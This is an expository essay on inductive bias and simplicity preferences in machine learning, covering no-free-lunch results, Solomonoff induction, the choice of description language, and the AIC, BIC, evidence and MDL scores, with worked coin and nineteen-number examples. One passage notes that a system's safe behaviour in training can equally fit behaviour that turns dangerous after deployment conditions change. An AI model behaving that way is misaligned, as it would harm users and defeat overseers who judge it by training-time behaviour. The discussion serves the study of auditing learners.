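# Simplicity Preferences in Learning Systems: How to State, Build, Measure and Audit Them

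## Why a learner needs a preference among rules that fit

A machine-learning system infers a general rule from a finite set of examples and applies it to new cases. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so the system needs a way to choose among them. One way is to prefer rules that are simple by some stated measure, such as the number of bits needed to write the rule down. This simplicity preference is an old idea, known in philosophy as Occam's razor. Engineers build such preferences into some systems on purpose. In others, especially neural networks, researchers have found preferences that arose as a by-product of the network's architecture and training. The preference matters most in cases the examples don't cover, where nothing else constrains the system's answers.

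### Nineteen numbers

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example of how little data alone determine. A function f maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

Most people guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But the cubic x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits because the product is zero at all three observed inputs. It gives f(0) = 9. The function can take any of 19 values at each of the 16 unobserved inputs, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data.

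Those functions split into 19 groups by their value at 0, which can be any whole number from 0 to 18. Fixing that value leaves 15 inputs free, so each group contains exactly 19^15 functions. All of these functions produce the same data, so a learner that works from the data alone must make the same guess whichever one is the true function. Its guess for f(0) is therefore right for one in nineteen of them, whatever method it uses.

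With n inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs observed, k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. At any unobserved input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions give each possible output. This is the counting form of the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Schaffer established in the 1990s. If every function carries equal weight, every learner has the same average error on unseen inputs, (k−1)/k. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives this figure in its version of the theorem.

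Across all possible histories, learners do not differ even in how their errors are distributed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of predicting on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. A rule that predicts the past will continue therefore has the same distribution of errors as a rule that always predicts the opposite.

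### How much the theorem rules out

The weak point is the equal weighting of all functions, which assumes that the cases one has seen carry no information about the cases one has not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that ranking learners in a world where nobody can learn is of little interest. There is also good evidence that the actual world is different. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets. On most of the datasets, the compressed labels and the network together took up far fewer bits than a plain listing of the labels. Labels drawn at random could almost never be compressed this much.

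In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes the equal weighting of problems as a tool for proving things about unequal weightings, and he does not believe that real problems are uniformly distributed. He argues that a learner's success depends on how well its preference matches the problems it meets, so showing that real problems are unevenly distributed does not by itself favour any particular learner. Without an assumption about that match, he points out, even cross-validation (trying several methods on held-out data and keeping the best) has no better formal justification than keeping the worst. A weaker claim still stands and is hard to dispute. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other such learner does well.

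A system that tries to learn the right preference from past tasks faces the same obstacle. Suppose each past task has revealed a complete function from n inputs to k outputs. There are k^n such functions, and if we number them, the series of tasks is itself a function from task number to function number. The same counting argument then applies to the series. Among all the series that agree with the past tasks, each of the k^n functions comes next equally often.

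Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes one function on the nineteen numbers, and survives each day only if it answers that day's input as f(x) = x would. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. If the population began with all functions in equal shares, only one in nineteen of these survivors lives through the fourth day. Survivors do better than chance on new inputs only if functions like f(x) = x had a larger share of the starting population.

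They raise the same objection to Goldblum and colleagues, whose appeal to the past success of low complexity relies on past tasks and leaves open what the complexity is low relative to. The objection seems logically right, but it matters less to someone who has to build or check one particular learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that many standard methods take both data and a set of candidate rules as inputs, and that one can sensibly ask how well a method does relative to those candidates. On that view, the theorem is mostly a reason to state the preference that a learner already contains.

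### Restricting the set, or ranking what is in it

The general name for such a preference is inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner choose one rule over another when both fit the training data. The usage goes back to Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins (1995) quote him in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* and give an example. A small blue cube stays put on a table and a small red sphere rolls off. A learner that favours colour concludes that blue things are stable, while a learner that looks only at shape concludes that cubes are. Both conclusions fit the observations, but they predict different behaviour for a blue sphere.

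A bias can work by restricting the set of rules or by ranking the rules within it. In the example with nineteen numbers, allowing only straight lines, ax + b, leaves 361 candidates, and only f(x) = x fits the three observations. Allowing all polynomials up to degree three leaves 130,321 candidates, of which 19 fit, one for each possible value at 0. So a restriction can rule out nearly all of the original 19^19 functions without narrowing down the value at 0.

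A learner can instead keep the larger set of rules and rank them, for example by preferring the lowest degree that fits. Given the three observations, this learner also picks f(x) = x. If a fourth observation is f(0) = 9, the learner restricted to lines has no rule that fits, whereas the learner that ranks by degree picks the cubic. Some systems revise their own bias as they learn, but the revision procedure is itself a bias, as Gordon and desJardins remark.

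### Probabilities and bits

Two common ways to write down a ranking are a prior, which assigns each rule a probability before any data come in, and a description length, which assigns each rule the number of bits needed to write it in a given code. Either can be converted to the other, because a rule with prior probability P has a description length of log2(1/P) bits. A rule with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and a rule with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* (Grünwald, 2004) calls this correspondence its most important observation.

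Code lengths are linked to probabilities by a condition on codes. For a reader to tell where each codeword ends, no codeword may be the start of another. The code that writes a, b and c as 0, 10 and 11 meets this condition, but it would not if c were 01, because 01 starts with the codeword for a. When a code meets the condition, the sum of 2^(−length) over all its codewords is at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), so these terms behave like probabilities. In the example they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Conversely, any set of probabilities yields a code with matching lengths, up to rounding.

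Few rules can have short descriptions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that at most 2^k rules can have a description of k bits or fewer. It also treats restricting the set of rules as a limiting case of ranking them, in which the excluded rules have infinite description length and hence zero probability.

In the nineteen-number example, suppose we describe a rule with one bit for which list it is on (lines, or polynomials up to degree three), followed by its number in that list. A line takes about 9.5 bits and a cubic about 18. The corresponding prior spreads half the probability evenly over the 361 lines and half evenly over the 130,321 polynomials, so each line gets 361 times the weight of an entry in the longer list. After the three observations, f(x) = x holds 362 units of weight, because it is on both lists, and the other 18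 fitting polynomials hold one unit each. The learner therefore predicts f(0) = 0 with probability 362/380, or about 95 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when all functions had equal weight.

But the lines could be replaced with another family of 361 rules, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which includes the cubic from the start of the example. The same arithmetic then puts 95 per cent of the probability on f(0) = 9. Most readers will feel that this family is a cheat. Ebtekar and colleagues, who constructed it, ask what makes it one, since the data support both families equally. They also observe that any prior counts as a simplicity preference under the code that matches it. "Simple" therefore has no meaning until someone names the description language, which is the code or programming language in which the lengths are counted.

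Fixing the code before seeing the data guards against the crudest abuse. As Grünwald says, once the data are known, one can always design a code that writes them as the single digit 1. Any code fixed beforehand has less than a one-in-a-million chance of compressing a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits, so compression that large is evidence of a pattern. Fixing the code in advance still leaves open which code to choose.

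The most ambitious choice of code is a general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine, which is a machine that can run any program. The block 0001 repeated a million times has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a typical record of four million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Anyone can prove that a string's complexity is low by giving a short program for it, but Goldblum and colleagues point out that a claim of high complexity cannot be verified. In practice, people use upper bounds and stand-ins. The measure remains the reference point for theory, including Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that weights every program by its length.

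### Preferences by design and preferences by accident

An explicit preference is one that somebody designed into the learner. The standard example is a penalty that grows with the size of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it). The training procedure minimises the error on the data plus this penalty, so it favours a rule with larger weights only if the rule fits the data enough better to offset the larger penalty.

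An implicit preference comes from the architecture or the training method without anyone specifying it. Linear regression with more weights than examples is a clear case. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, and the usual objective of minimising the error does not favour any of them. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights step by step in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. Suppose there are two weights and the one training example requires that they add up to 2. The settings (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit. If training starts from (0, 0), gradient descent raises both weights equally at every step, because both affect the error equally, and it stops at (1, 1), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares. With more weights and more examples, gradient descent still reaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares, provided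 training starts from zero.

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) caution against assuming that the smallest-norm fit is the simplest one. It is a theorem that gradient descent finds the smallest-norm fit, but whether a small norm counts as simplicity, or whether such a rule will predict well, depends on the problem at hand. They think the word "simple" has made these further claims seem better supported than they are. Their caution is a reason to record the measured property (small norm, short program, low degree) and to use "simple" only for that property.

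### New data and shifted data

Most learning theory assumes that the training examples and all later examples are drawn independently from a single probability distribution. Under that assumption, a simplicity preference can support a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on the error over new draws. Previously unseen data can still satisfy the assumption. For example, a new photograph may come from the same camera, pointed at the same street, as the training photographs. Distribution shift is any change in the distribution between training and later use, whether different inputs appear, the old inputs appear in different proportions, or the right answers change.

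Suppose that 4, 8 and 11 are the only inputs that occur in training. Then f(x) = x and the cubic rule are both perfect on new draws from the same source, so even a test set of a million such cases would not distinguish them. If all nineteen inputs occur equally often instead, the two rules disagree on 16 of the 19.

Yang and colleagues found the same split in language models solving problems made of nested subproblems. One model read everything written so far at each step. The other started a fresh context for each subproblem and passed back only the answer. On new problems like those in training, the first model caught up with the second once it had enough data. On problems whose written working was only modestly longer, the first model's accuracy collapsed while the second's held. A model that sees the whole text may learn to copy a value that happened to match the answer throughout training.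 That rule is shorter than solving the subproblem and works just as well until the text changes.

The work has a natural order for anyone responsible for a system under such a shift. They state the preference, with its measure and description language, before looking at the data. If the preference is to be explicit, they build it into the learner. They then measure what the trained system actually favours, since the architecture and optimiser may have added other preferences. From that measurement, they predict which of the fitting rules the system will follow on inputs where the rules disagree, and test the prediction on those inputs. With the nineteen numbers, this takes a minute, because a preference for low degree predicts the answer 0 at input 0 and one query can test that. For a large network, nobody can list the rules that fit the training data, and each of these steps is a research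 problem.

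## Choosing the language in which simplicity is measured

Programming languages are the most general description languages for stating a simplicity preference. Ray Solomonoff based a theory of prediction on them in 1964, and much of the argument over whether one language deserves priority has been about his theory.

### Solomonoff's prior

A universal machine U reads a program as a string of bits and prints a string of bits. Suppose the program comes from tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of ℓ bits then comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so a given 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts. Solomonoff's prior gives a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes it as

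M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print x, each cut off at the last bit the machine needs to read. A string gets more probability if its programs are short, and also if it has many of them. The predicted probability that a 1 comes after x is M(x1)/M(x), and prediction by this rule is Solomonoff induction. (Some programs print x and then fall silent, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one.)

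The theory's main guarantee bounds total log loss. A predictor's log loss on an outcome is log2(1/P) bits, where P is the probability it gave that outcome. If another predictor can run on U as a program of ℓ bits, Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most ℓ bits, however long the data run. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives the short derivation. A fraction 2^(−ℓ) of all coin-toss inputs begin with the other predictor's program, so M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that predictor gives x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the bound.

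If an ℓ-bit program prints the data exactly, the total loss is at most ℓ bits. Every wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, because the true outcome had probability 1/2 or less, so there are at most ℓ wrong guesses.

### Changing the machine

All of this depends on U. The invariance theorem limits how much. If V is another universal machine, then for every string x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity on the machine named and c is the length of an interpreter for V written for U. The proof is one step: put the interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x, and the result is a U-program for x. The constant c depends on the two machines and is the same for every x.

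Kolmogorov expected the choice between reasonable languages to change measured complexity by hundreds of bits, which would hardly matter for *War and Peace*. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, suggest 10,000 to 100,000 bits for ordinary programming languages, based on a rough analogy with interpreters that once fitted into a few kilobytes. They also quote Leonid Levin's warning that in many formulas complexity appears in an exponent, where only a constant of some tens of bits is tolerable. The prior is such a formula, so a difference of 100 bits changes the relative weight of two rules by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

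Two languages whose program lengths differ by at most 7 bits can give opposite predictions. Suppose that in language A, the program 0 prints zeros forever, and the instruction 1111111 means that the rest of the program is in language B. In language B, the program 0 prints ten zeros and then ones forever, and 1111111 means that the rest is in language A. Each language can express whatever the other can with at most 7 extra bits. But after ten zeros, the shortest program in A predicts another zero, while the shortest in B predicts a one.

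A learner now sees ten zeros. In language A, "zeros for ever" takes 1 bit and "ten zeros, then ones" takes 8, so the prior favours the constant sequence by 128 to 1. (Programs that switch back and forth add the same proportion to both sides.) The learner gives another zero a probability of 128/129, or about 99 per cent. With language B, the learner gives another zero a probability of 1/129, or under 1 per cent, after the same ten zeros.

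Neth draws the same contrast between a "natural" and a "gruesome" machine. "Gruesome" alludes to "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined as green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and which word needs the longer definition depends on which words the language starts with. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the puzzle to AI safety. For any condition that held throughout a system's training and fails once people use it, examples of safe behaviour from training are equally examples of behaviour that is safe while the condition holds and dangerous afterwards.

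If the true sequence is all zeros, the learner with language B loses 7 bits more than the learner with language A, all on the eleventh symbol, and the two agree from then on. That is within the guarantee, but the designer of language B could have put the switch after a million zeros. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes two situations covered by the phrase "up to a constant". If someone fixes two machines and then lets the data grow, the complexities per symbol converge, but if the machines are chosen after the data, the complexities can differ by any amount. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. Auditors are usually in the second situation, because the training data are already fixed when they choose the description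 language.

Any two Solomonoff priors almost surely converge in their predictions, so the usual reply is that more data will remove the disagreement. Neth grants the convergence but argues that it doesn't help a learner that someone can actually run. No program computes M exactly, so a real learner has to use a computable approximation, and Hilary Putnam (1963) showed that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Each bit of that sequence is 1 if the predictor, given the earlier bits, assigns 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise, so the predictor never gives the true next bit more than an even chance. Two approximations can fail on different sequences, and their predictions may then differ forever on the same evidence.

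Even the exact theory offers weaker guarantees for an agent that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior. AIXI explores too little to correct a bad prior, so the bias can last indefinitely. For example, if it starts out convinced that every untried action leads to disaster, it will never gather evidence against that belief.

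Attempts to single out a natural machine have not settled the choice. Levin constructed one and Chaitin another based on LISP, but Bauwens and colleagues found that neither had any essential later use. Requiring a machine to have a short interpreter on some reference machine only moves the choice to the reference machine, as Leike (2016) observes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid the choice either. Young proved that a weighted average of Solomonoff priors is itself a Solomonoff prior, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

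Any prior counts as a simplicity preference under its matching code, and Sterkenburg extends this point to Solomonoff induction. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a time limit such that the machine runs only that predictor within the limit. The predictor then counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Saying that a neural network approximates Solomonoff induction therefore rules out no computable predictor unless the machine is specified.

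### The measures people use

In practice, people rarely measure simplicity by program length. Yang and colleagues use "complexity measure" and "description language" interchangeably, so in their terms each measure below is a choice of language.

| Measure | What it scores as simple | Can one compute it? | What remains to choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter count | Few adjustable numbers | Yes, by counting | The family of formulas and the precision of each number |
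| Weight norm | Small weights | Yes, for a given network | The network's layout and the units of its inputs |
| Polynomial degree | Low powers of the input | Yes, for a given polynomial | The coordinates |
| Frequency | Slow variation across inputs | Yes with few inputs; by sampling with many | The coordinates |
| Circuit size | Few logic gates | The smallest circuit only for small functions, by exhaustive search | The permitted gates |
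| Program length | A short program, however slow | No, only upper bounds | The programming language and the encoding of the data |
| Program length plus the logarithm of running time | A short program that also finishes soon | Yes in principle, by a very long search | The same, and what counts as one step |

The last two rows differ in computability because some programs never finish. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes how to get steadily better upper bounds on program length by running all programs in parallel and keeping the shortest one that has printed the target. But a shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever print the target. Scoring programs by length plus log2 of the number of steps removes this difficulty. Once a program scores s, only programs of at most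 s bits that finish within 2^s steps can beat it, so the search is finite, though impractically long for anything large.

The measures can give sharply different results for the same rule. Ebtekar and colleagues mention 10⌊x/10⌋, which rounds a number down to a multiple of ten. It takes only a few characters of code, but the polynomial that reproduces it on the nineteen numbers of the earlier example has degree 18, the highest that any function on nineteen points can need. A learner that prefers low degree would try every polynomial of lower degree first. Similarly, sin(1000x) has a short formula but a high frequency.

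Changing the coordinates can reverse a ranking even within one measure. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an equation may be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. Exponential growth is not a polynomial of any degree in time, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Weight norm also depends on the choice of units. If an engineer records a distance in kilometres instead of metres, the weight on it must be a thousand times larger to give the same predictions, and its square is a million times larger. Theorems connect some of the measures, including weight norm and Kolmogorov complexity, but under conditions that specify the parametrisation.

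Program length depends on how the data are encoded as well as on the programming language. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) gives the example of quantifiers, words such as "all" and "most", whose order of complexity changes with the way they are written as bit strings. The paper proposes instead ranking quantifiers by how easily a machine-learning system learns them, and this ranking has so far stayed stable under comparable changes. This measure may suit the study of human concepts, but it risks being circular in an audit of a learning system, because what the system learns easily is what the audit is trying to explain.

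### One parameter, any number of points

Parameter count is the easiest measure to compute, but it can mislead badly. In a classic example, the family sin(ax) has one adjustable number, a, just like the family of straight lines ax. Yet for any list of plus and minus signs, however long, some value of a gives sin(ax) those signs at the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on.

A suitable a is π times a whole number whose last digit is 1. The tens digit is 1 if the sign at 0.1 should be minus and 0 if it should be plus, the hundreds digit sets the sign at 0.01 in the same way, and so on. Multiplying the whole number by each point moves the digit for that point to just before the decimal point, where it decides the sine's sign. For minus, plus, minus at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, this gives a = 1011π. At 0.1 the sine's argument is 101.1π. Whole multiples of 2π make no difference, which leaves 1.1π, where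 the sine is negative. At 0.01 the argument is 10.11π, which leaves 0.11π, and the sine is positive. At 0.001 it is 1.011π, and the sine is negative.

The number a is therefore a lookup table. It grows by one digit for each new point, so there is no compression if description length is measured in digits, even though the parameter count stays at one. This works only for suitably placed points. For example, no value of a gives plus, plus, minus, plus at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Still, a learner that judged simplicity by parameter count alone would rank this family as simple as straight lines, and a perfect fit from it would be no evidence about the next point. Counting parameters makes sense only if the precision of each one is limited.

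### Does any language have a special claim?

Sterkenburg denies that Solomonoff's theory picks out a privileged notion of simplicity, and his argument does not rest only on the choice of machine. One can define exactly the same class of predictors without mentioning program length, as weighted averages over a suitable class of hypotheses. These predictors are guaranteed to succeed eventually because they give some weight to every hypothesis in the class, and it's unclear what a preference for short programs adds to that explanation. Any computable approximation loses the guarantee. He concludes that the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that it is more useful to study the bias a given method actually has.

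Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity can't be defined absolutely, and they replace it with accessibility, which depends on what information one already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command will fetch it on a computer with an internet connection. They model a learner's "information vantage point" as a universal machine U with an extra tape q, which holds everything already available to the learner, such as software, datasets and interpreters for other languages. The predictor M^q is Solomonoff induction on this machine, where programs can read q.

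Their theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor whose code is p. For every data sequence x,

L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c.

Here L is total log loss, and c depends only on U. MI^q(p : x) is the information p adds about x to what is already in q, measured as the number of bits by which access to p shortens the description of x given q. The proof resembles the one for the older bound. A universal machine that can read p can also run it, so the rival's probability for x is at most a constant times the probability that a universal predictor with access to both p and q assigns to x. MI^q(p : x) is by definition the logarithm of the ratio of the universal predictor's probability to M^q(x).

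Suppose x records 1,000 fair coin tosses. A rival predictor with x written into its code loses almost nothing, while M^q loses about 1,000 bits. The theorem permits this gap because the rival's code contains 1,000 bits of information about x. If the code instead contained an equally long string of unrelated random bits, it would have almost no information about x, and the theorem would permit almost no advantage over M^q. A companion theorem limits where such information can come from. If an r-bit program reads q and tosses coins to produce a rival, the rival's code will contain, on average, at most about r bits of extra information about x. Someone who has only q therefore has no reliable way to write a predictor much better than M^q.

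This makes progress on one version of the language problem. Under the older bound, the penalty for using the wrong language could be as large as the full length of an interpreter, perhaps tens of thousands of bits. If q already contains the interpreter, the penalty is only the length of the address needed to locate it. The choice of language also has a justification that Solomonoff's theory did not provide, because q is a fact about the learner's situation.

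It does not restore a privileged measure of simplicity, though. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that when q is finite, M^q is ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine. The theorem holds for every q, and the arrangement of q affects the prior because items with shorter addresses get more weight. Their example is the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, where directions to a book are as long as the book unless the shelving favours some volumes. Sterkenburg allows that there may be independent arguments for a particular machine, but suspects they would really be arguments for a particular inductive bias. Appealing to the information a learner has seems to be an argument of that kind, and perhaps a good one.

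In the toy languages, the learners using A and B are within 7 bits of each other on every sequence, so a guarantee with a 7-bit constant covers both, yet they make opposite predictions about the eleventh symbol. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a careful choice of U keeps the constants small. Smaller constants leave less room for learners to disagree, but this approach relies on people agreeing on U. The bound also limits only the total loss, not when it occurs. After a distribution shift, a learner could incur all of it on the first few unfamiliar inputs, where mistakes may matter most.

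The theorem applies to log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. If the score is instead the number of wrong guesses, M^q gets every bit wrong on some sequence, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on that same sequence. M^q also ignores running time and is uncomputable, so nobody can run it beside a trained network to see where they differ. A simplicity preference that people can check has to use a measure they can compute, in a language they fixed before seeing the data, and they have to justify that language from knowledge of the problem.

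## Scoring candidate models by fit and complexity

Statisticians have several computable scores for choosing among a few candidate models, a narrower task than ranking every possible program. A model here is a family of probability distributions, usually with adjustable parameters. Each score weighs how well a model fits the data against how flexible it is.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. In one model the coin is fair and nothing is adjustable. In the other, heads has a fixed but unknown probability θ. Under the fair coin every sequence of 100 tosses has probability 2^(−100), so recording the result takes 100 bits. In the other model the best-fitting value is θ = 0.6, and at that value the cost is

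60 log2(1/0.6) + 40 log2(1/0.4) ≈ 97.1 bits.

The fitted coin always fits the data at least as well as the fair one, because θ = 0.5 is among the values it can take. Choosing by fit alone would therefore almost always select the larger model, even when the coin is fair. The scores differ in whether the 2.9 bits saved outweigh the penalty for the extra parameter.

### Penalties that count parameters

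The Akaike information criterion is

AIC = −2 ln P(data | θ̂) + 2k,

where θ̂ is the best-fitting setting of the parameters, k is the number of parameters, and a lower score is better. Dividing by 2 ln 2 converts the score to bits, and the penalty becomes about 1.44 bits per parameter. As Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, explain, the penalty corrects the loss on the data used for fitting so that it approximates the loss on new data. In large samples a fitted parameter beats the true value by about 0.72 bits on its own data, on average, and loses to the true value by about 0.72 bits on a new sample of the same size. The penalty makes up the whole gap. For the coin, AIC comes to 98.5 bits, which favours the fitted coin.

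The Bayesian information criterion uses a penalty that grows with the number of observations, n:

BIC = −2 ln P(data | θ̂) + k ln n.

BIC adds a penalty of ½ log2 n bits for each parameter, or 3.3 bits for 100 tosses. This brings the biased coin's total to 100.4 bits, compared with 100 for the fair coin, so BIC favours the fair coin. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, derived the formula by giving every model some prior probability and finding the most probable one given the data. The details of the prior contribute only a bounded amount as n grows, so Schwarz dropped them. The BIC penalty is larger than the AIC penalty from eight observations onwards.

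AIC and BIC disagree because AIC estimates which model will predict best, while BIC estimates which model is most probably true. With 100 tosses, AIC switches to the fitted coin at 58 heads and BIC at 61, and the same thresholds apply to tails. If the coin is fair, AIC therefore chooses wrongly in about 13 per cent of runs and BIC in about 3.5 per cent. As runs get longer, AIC's error rate approaches 16 per cent and BIC's falls towards zero.

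In exchange, BIC is slower to detect a small real bias, which can make its predictions worse. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, cite a proof that no method can fully combine the strengths of both penalties, although one newer method comes very close. Neither penalty requires believing that the truth is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe such trade-offs as a way to balance the risk of missing real patterns against the risk of fitting noise.

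### Evidence

Bayesian evidence, also called the marginal likelihood, does not count parameters. It is the probability of the data under the model before any fitting, averaged over a prior p(θ) on the parameters:

P(data | model) = ∫ P(data | θ) p(θ) dθ.

With a uniform prior on θ, the integral for the coin is 60! × 40! / 101!, which corresponds to about 100.1 bits. The odds favor the fair coin by 1.1 to 1, which is nearly a tie.

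The unknown coin scores 3 bits worse than its best fit, even though the formula contains no penalty, because a model's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to 1. The fair coin puts 96 per cent of its probability on results between 40 and 60 heads. The unknown coin gives all 101 head counts equal probability, so only 21 per cent falls in that range. It does far better than the fair coin on lopsided results. A sequence with 90 heads takes 51 bits under the unknown coin and 100 under the fair coin, while a sequence with 50 heads takes 103 bits under the unknown coin and still 100 under the fair coin.

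The only reason this constraint doesn't apply to the figure of 97.1 bits is that θ was chosen after the tosses. If we gave each sequence its probability under its own best-fitting θ, the probabilities would add up to about 13.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) approximates the evidence as the probability of the data at the best fit, multiplied by the width of the range of parameters that fit well and divided by the width of the prior. For the coin, the ratio of the two widths is about 0.12, which is a penalty of 3.0 bits. Ten times as many tosses would narrow the well-fitting range by a factor of √10, reducing the ratio to 0.039 and raising the penalty to 4.7 bits. The penalty for a parameter is therefore ½ log2 n bits plus a constant that depends on the prior, and BIC keeps only the ½ log2 n term.

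### Code lengths

Two-part MDL (minimum description length) chooses the model that gives the shortest complete message. The message states the parameters and then the data encoded with their help:

L(data) = min over θ of [L(θ) + log2(1/P(data | θ))].

Here L(θ) is the number of bits needed to state θ in a code fixed beforehand. A worked example in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* uses nine alternatives, each taking log2 9 ≈ 3.2 bits to name. If the nine are θ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the message for 60 heads takes 100.3 bits, slightly more than with the fair coin. A finer list, from 0.01 to 0.99, raises the total to 103.7 bits without improving the fit.

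The best precision depends on how much data there is. With 64 heads in 100 tosses, using 0.6 instead of 0.64 adds half a bit to the encoded data, while choosing from the finer list takes 3.5 more bits. With 640 heads in 1,000 tosses, using 0.6 adds 4.9 bits, so the finer list gives a shorter total. In general, the useful number of grid points grows as √n, which again gives ½ log2 n bits per parameter. The principle doesn't determine how to design the code for the parameters, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls a main problem with two-part codes.

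Prequential coding avoids stating the parameters at all. It predicts each observation from the ones before it and adds up the costs:

L(data) = Σ log2(1/P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))).

Prequential code length measures how well a model predicts while it is still learning, so it depends on the prediction rule. Predicting coin tosses with the raw frequency of heads fails after a single head, because the rule then gives tails a probability of zero, and a tail would take infinitely many bits to encode. Laplace's rule avoids this by giving heads a probability of (h + 1)/(m + 2) after h heads in m tosses.

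For the coin, this prequential code length matches the evidence exactly. The numerators of the predictions run through 1, 2, …, 60 for heads and 1, 2, …, 40 for tails, and the denominators run through 2, 3, …, 101. The product of the predictions is therefore 60! × 40! / 101!, which equals the integral, whatever the order of the tosses. For example, in a run of three tosses, the probability of heads-heads-tails is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and that of heads-tails-heads is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

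The match arises because the probability of any sequence is the product of its successive conditional probabilities, and Laplace's rule gives the conditional probabilities that follow from a uniform prior. Grünwald and Roos describe the same match between the rule (h + ½)/(m + 1) and another standard prior, Jeffreys' prior, which would give a code length of 100.7 bits here. For most models beyond coins and dice, predicting with fitted parameters only approximates the evidence.

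With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the proportion is unchanged but the fitted coin saves 29 bits before any penalty. Every score then favours it by at least 24 bits.

| Score | Question it answers | 60 heads in 100 | 600 heads in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin | (for comparison) | 100.0 bits | 1,000.0 bits |
| Fitted coin, no penalty | How well can the model be made to fit? | 97.1 | 971.0 |
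| AIC | Which model will predict new data best? | 98.5 | 972.4 |
| BIC | Which model is most probable, given plenty of data? | 100.4 | 975.9 |
| Evidence, uniform prior | How probable were the data before fitting? | 100.1 | 975.6 |
| Two-part MDL, nine values of θ | How short is a message stating θ and then the tosses? | 100.3 | 974.1 |
| Prequential, Laplace's rule | How well does the model predict as it learns? | 100.1 | 975.6 |

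### Where the scores mislead

Evidence depends on the width of the prior. If the prior for the coin is uniform between 0.5 and 0.7 instead of between 0 and 1, the evidence for 60 heads in 100 improves to about 97.9 bits. The odds are now more than 4 to 1 in favor of the unknown coin over the fair one, although its prediction for the next toss hardly changes. *The prior can generally only be understood* (2017) points out that this sensitivity is hard to notice because the features of the prior that cause it may not affect the fitted model.

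A parameter with no natural limits makes the problem worse. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, generated 100 noisy points from a sloping straight line and compared a constant, a line and a parabola. When the prior on the slope had a standard deviation of about 0.3, the evidence favoured the line. When they widened it to 100, the evidence favoured the constant by odds of about 7 to 1, and widening it further would have increased those odds without limit.

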